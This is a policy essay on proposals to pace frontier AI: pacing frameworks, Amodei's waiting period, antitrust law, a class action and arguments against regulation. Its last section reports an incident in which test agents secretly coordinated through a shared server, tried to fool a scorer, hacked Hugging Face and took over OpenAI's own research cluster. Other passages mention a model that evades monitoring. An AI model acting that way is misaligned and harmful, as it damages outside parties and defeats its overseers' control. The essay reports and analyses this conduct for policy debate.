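Five state legislators took this view in a joint statement that the New York State Assembly published on September 3, 2026. They were the lead sponsors of the frontier safety laws in California (Scott Wiener), New York (Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes) and Illinois (Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen). They called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, though they did not want it to replace legislation.

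This is a notable admission from people who write such laws. But the statement is only a page long and leaves the terms to the labs. It asks them to cooperate until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capabilities, but doesn't propose a way to measure either.

### Amodei's two essays

Nine days later, Anthropic's chief executive published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

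His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei also wanted new laws, but he thought the labs should set standards in parallel because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The government would only need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him. He did not ask it to take part in the labs' discussions.

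Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the second essay.

That essay appeared on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now outlines a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and rest on five principles, which Parekh summarizes:

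1. Labs assess the risks whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test the models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Every frontier lab hosts embedded evaluators.
4. A lab has to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Above certain capability thresholds, a lab cannot train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

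The second principle goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June, which left open whether the government could stop a lab from using a model internally. The fifth is the closest Amodei comes to a readiness test for alignment, but someone would have to decide what counts as a matching gain.

Amodei also wants labs to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but says Amodei asserts more than he argues that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control its kill switch.

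### A speed limit on self-improvement

The fourth principle is the newest. Amodei calls it dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. Today's models cannot do this, but he thinks they may soon be able to. He wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

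The comparison is apt because a fixed wait adds proportionally more to the development cycle as the cycle gets shorter. Suppose a lab needs six months to get from one model to the next and can make no progress during a 90-day wait. The wait lengthens the cycle by half. If AI later cuts the work to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. In practice the delay would be smaller, because the lab's staff and older models could keep working on the successor while the new model waited.

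The wait applies even if the model has passed every test, but it restricts only research that makes future models more capable. Safety researchers could use the new model from the first day, so alignment research would have the best available tool two or three months before capabilities research did.

Labs could easily get around the rule if its terms were loosely defined. A lab could improve its models in many small steps and claim that no version was significantly more capable than the last, much as it could train in instalments under the Sanders-Casar pause. It could also describe capabilities research as safety research, since work such as making a model better at following complicated instructions is plausibly both.

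Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is scathing about how short it is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level. Waiting 14 days per generation would add at most 84 days. Waiting 90 days would add 540, or about a year and a half, which is within the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing as a whole. Häggström compares the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who he thinks should stop. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow down to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate.

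### What the labs have done so far

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice is the six-week delay in pretraining its next model, which it will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more are following, including some of the most senior. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, a concern separate from alignment.

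*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that only Anthropic's own documents show when training was supposed to start, and that nobody outside the company will see when it does. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. That disclosure makes the announcement less new but more credible because, as the post concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after the first essay and two more on November 9.

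OpenAI matched the pledge on embedded evaluators within hours. Two days later, Altman wrote that labs did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. By then, OpenAI was preparing a safety case before any reinforcement learning run it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman said the older safety policies had focused too much on finished models. OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

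Altman and Brockman published their essay on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that it proposes two principles. The first would set limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and these limits can rise as safety techniques improve. The second would require proof of sufficient safeguards before a lab passes each capability threshold. This closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but Amodei would have the law enforce the thresholds, while OpenAI would leave them to standards the labs agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not specify where the limits on intelligence would be set, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

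Google has shown less sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, although Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September. Release dates are a poor measure of how fast a lab is training, so Google may have slowed without outsiders seeing it. OpenAI has complained of the same uncertainty about its rivals. The apparent consensus of September 12 had not produced a common pace by the end of November.

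### The terms an agreement would need

The labs could agree to limit training computation, which is fairly easy to measure, but better algorithms let a lab build a stronger model with the same amount. They could also agree on a waiting period, which requires only set dates and a definition of which models it covers. OpenAI prefers to limit capability itself, measured by perplexity and other tests.

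Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

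OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has admitted that the labs' figures would be hard to compare, according to Diario TI. One reason is that labs divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰⁰. A lab that divides the passage into 1,000 fragments would report a perplexity of 8, while a lab that divides it into 1,500 would report 4, making its model look much more capable. The labs could correct for this by averaging over letters instead of fragments, but they would still need a common test text that none of their models had been trained on. Pachocki also conceded that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which have made recent models much better at difficult problems.

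An agreement that leaves out one strong lab lets that lab take the lead. Anthropic's condition for a pause, which Felstead quotes, is that several well-resourced labs in more than one country stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped. An agreement among American labs alone would be easier to reach, but it would be safe only while they kept their lead over foreign labs.

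Amodei bases his idea of embedded evaluators on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a lab follows its stated training and security practices, and help assess the alignment of both training methods and finished models. For a pacing agreement, they could examine the computing logs to see whether a lab had used a new model to help develop its successor too soon. They could also settle the blogger's doubts about Anthropic's delay.

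Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. So an outsider can obtain and publish a figure that matters a great deal for a speed limit. But METR is a nonprofit that works inside a lab with the lab's consent, whereas a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank cannot send it away.

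Evaluators could also protect the labs' secrets. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures, which would show rivals how close they are. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. An evaluator who reported only whether each lab kept to the limit would reveal much less.

In the two-lab example, a lab that expects its rival to hold back earns 23 more by breaking the agreement. If evaluators caught nine cheats in ten, a penalty of about 26 would deter the lab, compared with 230 if they caught only one in ten. Good evaluators would therefore let the labs agree on modest penalties. The labs could write these into a contract, but courts generally will not enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law.

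The labs could agree to speed up again on a fixed date, which is clear but may come before the alignment research is ready. Or they could make speeding up depend on a safety test, which OpenAI would initially base on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is easier to check than alignment, but Brockman expects the current method of reading a model's written reasoning to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

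The most complete proposal Felstead describes is from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other labs, once notified, stop developing similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and all the labs resume once they meet safety thresholds set in advance. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme around dangerous capabilities, so using it for alignment would require a test of the model's aims.

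### Why antitrust law stands in the way

A pact between labs to slow down could violate antitrust law, because it is an agreement not to compete in one respect. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to limit output, and a court could well see a promise by rivals to stop developing and releasing products as an agreement to limit output.

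The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. Felstead compares several versions of the Alaga-Schuett scheme. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement. If all the labs sign a formal agreement, the risk of automatic illegality is significant. A middle version, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

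Commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause work, but they also give an antitrust plaintiff strong evidence that the labs made an agreement. A pact vague enough to be legally safe probably wouldn't slow any lab down.

The labs might also lose under case-by-case weighing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so an industry cannot defend itself by arguing that competition is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, because a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation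 to find out.

The labs have two possible ways around the automatic rule. One is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a court weighs a restriction case by case if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Labs that set up a joint testing programme could probably agree not to use each other's confidential results commercially. They might also be able to defend holding a model back briefly while the programme examined it. A general limit on how fast each lab may improve its models is much harder to defend as ancillary, because slowing down is the purpose of the agreement.

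The other is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for joint research and extended to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures case by case. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual triple amount. Joint research on alignment or testing methods should easily qualify. However, the act probably would not cover a pacing agreement, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell or what other research they do outside the venture, and a pacing agreement would restrict both.

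### The class action

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit six days after the September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Amodei published his proposal on September 12 and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed that day. They also cite the employees' July letter, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

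The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but he thinks private deals between profit-seeking companies make this more likely.

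The subscribers' case looks difficult. Companies that behave alike have not necessarily agreed to do so, and the public statements contain no schedule, limit or penalty. Altman's most definite promise that day was about evaluators, which do not reduce output. The July letter asked the government to act, and antitrust law largely protects companies that jointly lobby for a law. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which is harder because Anthropic released a stronger model four days after they sued.

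However, courts have sometimes inferred an agreement when one company publicly proposed a plan and its rivals then acted on it. Every later step the labs take in parallel could strengthen the plaintiffs' argument, even if each lab has its own reasons for taking it.

The case is still open. A judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, according to a November 16 report, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

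Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year. The court would triple the $600 million in damages to $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to stay away from meetings about pacing until the case is over.

The five state legislators can't protect the labs from such suits by asking them to cooperate. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do, and a joint statement by legislators does neither.

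### Three ways to remove the obstacle

| | Agency guidance | Exemption by statute | Law that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs a new act of Congress** | No | Usually | Yes |
| **Who chooses the pace** | The labs | The labs, within the exemption's terms | Congress or an agency |
| **Protects labs from private suits** | No | Yes, if they keep to its terms | Yes, for what the law requires |
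| **Binds a lab that refuses to join** | No | No | Yes |

Guidance is the quickest option. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their rules on cooperation between competitors, and several commenters have asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI labs. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when the agencies would weigh a pause case by case instead of automatically condemning it. Such guidelines would reassure labs that want to share test results or discuss common standards.

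However, the agencies can promise only that they won't sue, and subscribers and state attorneys general still could. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials who knew of an agreement and tacitly approved it could not make it lawful unless Congress had given them that power. Amodei's "narrow waiver" would therefore need a basis in statute to protect the labs fully.

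The labs might be able to agree on a common pace under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and it gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. Congress intended the section for mobilizing industry, so a court might doubt whether it covers a slowdown. Using it also requires a willing president, and Trump rejected calls for regulation in September.

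Congress could instead write a new antitrust exemption for pacing. The exemption would have to keep the labs from using safety meetings to divide up customers or delay each other's products for profit. Felstead opposes a general exemption for this reason and wants a narrow one with strict conditions. Congress could limit it to a published agreement, have an independent evaluator attend the meetings, and set an expiry date. But the exemption would only make joining legal, so a lab that expected to gain from its rivals' restraint could stay out and keep developing its models.

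If the law set the limit, the labs would not need an agreement with one another, and obeying a binding mandate is not a conspiracy among competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution. A mandate would also apply to labs that refuse to join a pact, and it could impose penalties without relying on a contract. Amodei's waiting period would work this way, since each lab would wait its own 60 or 90 days regardless of what its rivals did.

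Writing in June, Felstead thought such a law was the least likely remedy in the near term. But a new exemption would also have to pass Congress, so anyone who thinks Congress is too slow to impose a pace should expect it to be too slow to legalize a detailed private agreement on one. Until Congress acts, the labs can take steps that need no agreement, such as admitting evaluators, adopting their own waiting periods and publishing the results. Each lab would bear the burden alone, with no assurance that its rivals were doing the same.

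## The case against a legislated slowdown

David Sacks thinks the labs should slow down on their own if they believe their own warnings. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In a post on September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption or an approval process in return. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post.

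Nvidia's Jensen Huang goes further. He thinks a company should pause if it finds that its product is unsafe, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Opponents of a legislated slowdown have different reasons for their position, and some are much better than others.

### Customers and courts as the check on labs

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that the market already rewards alignment. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote on September 15 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He expects any lab that neglects alignment to fall behind (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). His example is Muse, a model that Meta delayed for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says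 AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Sacks adds that a lab whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous legal claims, so after the Hugging Face attack it is good business to give up some power for predictability.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument, since the model did not reliably stay within its authorization. But customers can react only to what they notice, and an ordinary user would never see that Astra's replacement was sometimes better at evading monitoring. The Hugging Face attack involved no customers and harmed another company.

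Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only up to what a company can pay. Suppose a lab with $200 billion in assets is considering releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the lab can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 billion. It would gain from the release if the model earned $3 billion.

Europe is about to rely more on liability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the approach Sacks prefers, but the EU has also kept the AI Act's duties and recall power.

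Zuckerberg's argument would be much better supported if embedded evaluators found that labs fix hidden deception as promptly as the failures users complain about. The market is not enough if labs fix visible defects but release models with hidden ones.

### Rules that favour the companies asking for them

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control over their regulator and use it to keep out competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting this. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks called testing before release a "DMV for AI" in August 2026, referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

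Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how the rules could favour large labs. An audit costs about the same whatever a company earns, unlike liability, which grows with the harm the company's products do. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of the revenue of a lab earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million. The article gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

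Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

Most of the bills would spare the start-up in this example. The FRONTIER Act requires annual audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and at that size the same audit would cost 6% of spending. The aviation example is also weaker than it looks, because the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares, while the Federal Aviation Administration certified aircraft as safe. After Congress opened the market in 1978, new airlines entered with the safety rules still in force, so a safety regulator can coexist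 with competition if it doesn't control who may compete.

As for Amodei's motives, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. In his November essay, Amodei also says he would keep labs liable for carelessness even if they had followed the law, which answers part of the charge of self-interest. A rule can also be sensible even if its sponsor profits from it.

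The charge is harder to answer for open models, because their developers could never comply with a law that required them to be able to withdraw a model. Townhall says Meta is the competitor with the most to lose, and puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Supporters of regulation can reply that a release nobody can undo needs the most careful check, but they should admit that the check might end open releases near the frontier.

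A final bill's thresholds and its rules on who may become an evaluator would show how far it favours incumbents. After that, the best evidence would be whether new companies keep reaching the frontier. Avoiding legislation does not guarantee equal treatment either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the White House's private testing framework.

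### What delay would cost

Sacks says approval would "slow us down horribly", but his September post includes no estimate of the loss. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work, which takes 18 months at full speed.

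In the policy Gan quantifies in most detail, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year's wait the lab needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep to that schedule. The rest goes to safety research. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

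The 8% figure applies if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. If research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, a version of the policy with a 7.5-month pause loses 4.1% of the five-year value.

Nobody has measured any of this. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not weigh lost services against lower risk. A rough comparison is possible if the only harm from a catastrophe is assumed to be the loss of five years of services. On average, the public then gets 25% of the possible value at full speed and 80% with the delay (a 92% chance of getting 87%). The policy removes about 94% of the accumulated hazard, so on this crude measure it is worthwhile whenever the risk at full speed exceeds about 14%. That threshold would be lower if the comparison counted the people a catastrophe would kill, and higher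 if it counted patients whom faster AI might have saved.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. According to *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, he assumes that people would live about 1,400 years once superintelligence had stopped ageing. For someone with 40 years left, even a 3% chance of that is worth an expected 42 years, so launching with a 97% risk of disaster would be better than never launching.

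However, most of the proposed laws would delay superintelligence rather than forbid it. At Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, a 90-day delay gives each person about a 0.6% chance of dying before superintelligence can help them, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of disaster by about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

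The result also depends on counting only people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that this is the correct moral view. Bostrom (2003) had concluded that, for utilitarians who count all future people, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that people rarely accept devastating losses for such reasons in other fields. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the 2026 paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

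Researchers could find out how much good depends on having the next model soon, though no experiment can decide how much future people count. Amodei told a conference in September that companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. If so, existing models could deliver much of the benefit during a slowdown. His estimate is only a guess, and his company, Anthropic, sells those models. Better evidence would come from comparing successive models on real medical research and counting the useful results that only the newest one could produce.

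### Rules written before the facts are known

Anthropic itself used to make this argument, when it did not call for an approval law in 2023 and 2024. Later events partly support it. A licensing law written then might well have focused on release and biological weapons, while the accidents of 2026 involved hacking during tests.

Even a law aimed at the right danger can set limits that conflict. Gan's regulator must limit both monthly risk and delay before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In the main scenario, that research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17 months even with all of the lab's computing power. The lab has 30 months in total. If safety research were half as productive as estimated, it would need 34 months, and the lab could not obey both limits.

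Congress would therefore have to decide in advance whether predictable dates or a limit on risk matters more. A law that reserves a fixed share of computing power for safety research makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, whereas a law that caps the risk makes the dates uncertain.

But waiting for better information is also risky. In Gan's model, a late pause cannot make up for earlier breaches of the risk limit. Congress can make early mistakes easier to correct by giving a law an expiry date or requiring regular updates.

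California's incident reports offer a way to check this objection. If the most serious incidents keep falling outside the categories in the law, the opponents are right that legislators cannot yet identify what to regulate. There is less reason to delay legislation if the categories still cover those incidents as models improve.

### Political control over releases

In his August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued against concentrating the power of advanced AI in a few companies, institutions or governments. A law controlling model releases would give one public office power over every frontier lab. The Fable 5 directive, aimed at a company that had fallen out with the administration, showed how officials might use that power. A future government could also approve its allies' models quickly, or make approval depend on how a model answers political questions.

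This objection is serious, because people who trust the current government will not always like the next one. But the government stopped Fable 5 without any law on release, and a good statute could restrain officials. Without one, the decision to release a model still rests with a few lab executives and whichever officials can pressure them.

Outsiders should watch whether officials treat models with similar test results alike, regardless of the developers' relationships with the president. They can check this only if the results are public, so any law governing model releases should require that the results be published.

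### Whether the danger is overstated

Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says nobody can hold back its development, according to iDNES.cz. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a technical reason for doubt. He has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because predicting text does not give them an adequate understanding of the physical world. In May 2025, Sacks called loss of control a legitimate worry but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm.

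OpenAI's agents have now broken into another company, though they were nowhere near the superintelligence that LeCun considers out of reach for such models. Even if he is right about that limit, a large group of hacking agents could cause great damage. But no known incident at the leading labs has come close to the deaths or billion-dollar losses described in the bills, and a break-in does not show that AI could take over the world.

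LeCun's view would look much stronger if the length of tasks AI can complete stopped growing for a year or two while labs kept adding computing power. So far it has kept growing. Sacks conceded in September that he cannot see what the labs see in their unreleased models. Independent evaluators can, and their findings would be more convincing than the labs' warnings or the president's confidence.

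### The White House Accord

Opponents of a new law can point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement Trump signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

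The one-page accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and for each company to prevent its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.

Under the White House's AI accord, the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves, which should worry anyone who fears regulatory capture. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, though Desai's own firm sells AI audits.

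The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Customers or investors might sue a company for deception if it falsely claimed to have had an audit, but that would punish the company for the false claim, not for the unsafe model. The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must hold back a release. It says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of the labs. Their report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, around the start of February. So officials are already watching the labs' voluntary promises,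 and they have other ways to pressure the labs.

The task force met the signatories on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to announce a process for putting controls in place by December 31, when their internal teams and auditors are also due. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but will only "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

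OpenAI has already brought in its four evaluators, and The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will all have outside auditors about three months after signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would take about a year and a half to require them. But an auditor's bad report would go to the company's board, which could still allow the release.

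## Would delaying release delay the danger?

A board, judge or agency that blocks a release keeps the model from customers, but the lab's staff can usually keep using it. Whether blocking the release makes anyone safer depends on how the harm would occur.

Criminals can't misuse a model they can't access. Each month of delay postpones attacks that rely on the model and gives software makers time to fix flaws. Other harms require only a trained model running on a lab's computers, so delaying release would not delay them.

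| Harm | Would a ban on release prevent it? | What a rule would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Yes, while the ban lasts | Release |
| A misaligned agent harming its customers | Yes, while the ban lasts | Release |
| Escape from a test or a training run | No | Training and testing |
| Theft of the weights | No | Security inside the lab |
| AI research that leads to a stronger model | No | Internal use |

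An unreleased model can also become a public danger if someone steals it, because the thief can misuse, sell or publish the copy. A lab that serves millions of customers has to run copies of the weights in more places, so a ban on release may lower this risk slightly, but the remaining copies could still be stolen.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented escape led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The company uses such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

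Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that a server from which they all installed software could also carry messages, and on July 8 one agent set up a message board there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

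Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings. But they had read a public description of the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions as a motive. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

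The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. From July 13, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. They gained full control of a research cluster before a security alert on July 19 led staff to discover them.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on releasing it would have changed nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model named in the reports, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026).

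A model may even be more dangerous inside the lab than outside it. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses on its public products. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and control software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Laws that require testing before release would lead labs to run more tests of very capable models with weaker safeguards, so these laws would also have to set security standards for the tests.

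OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May 12, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

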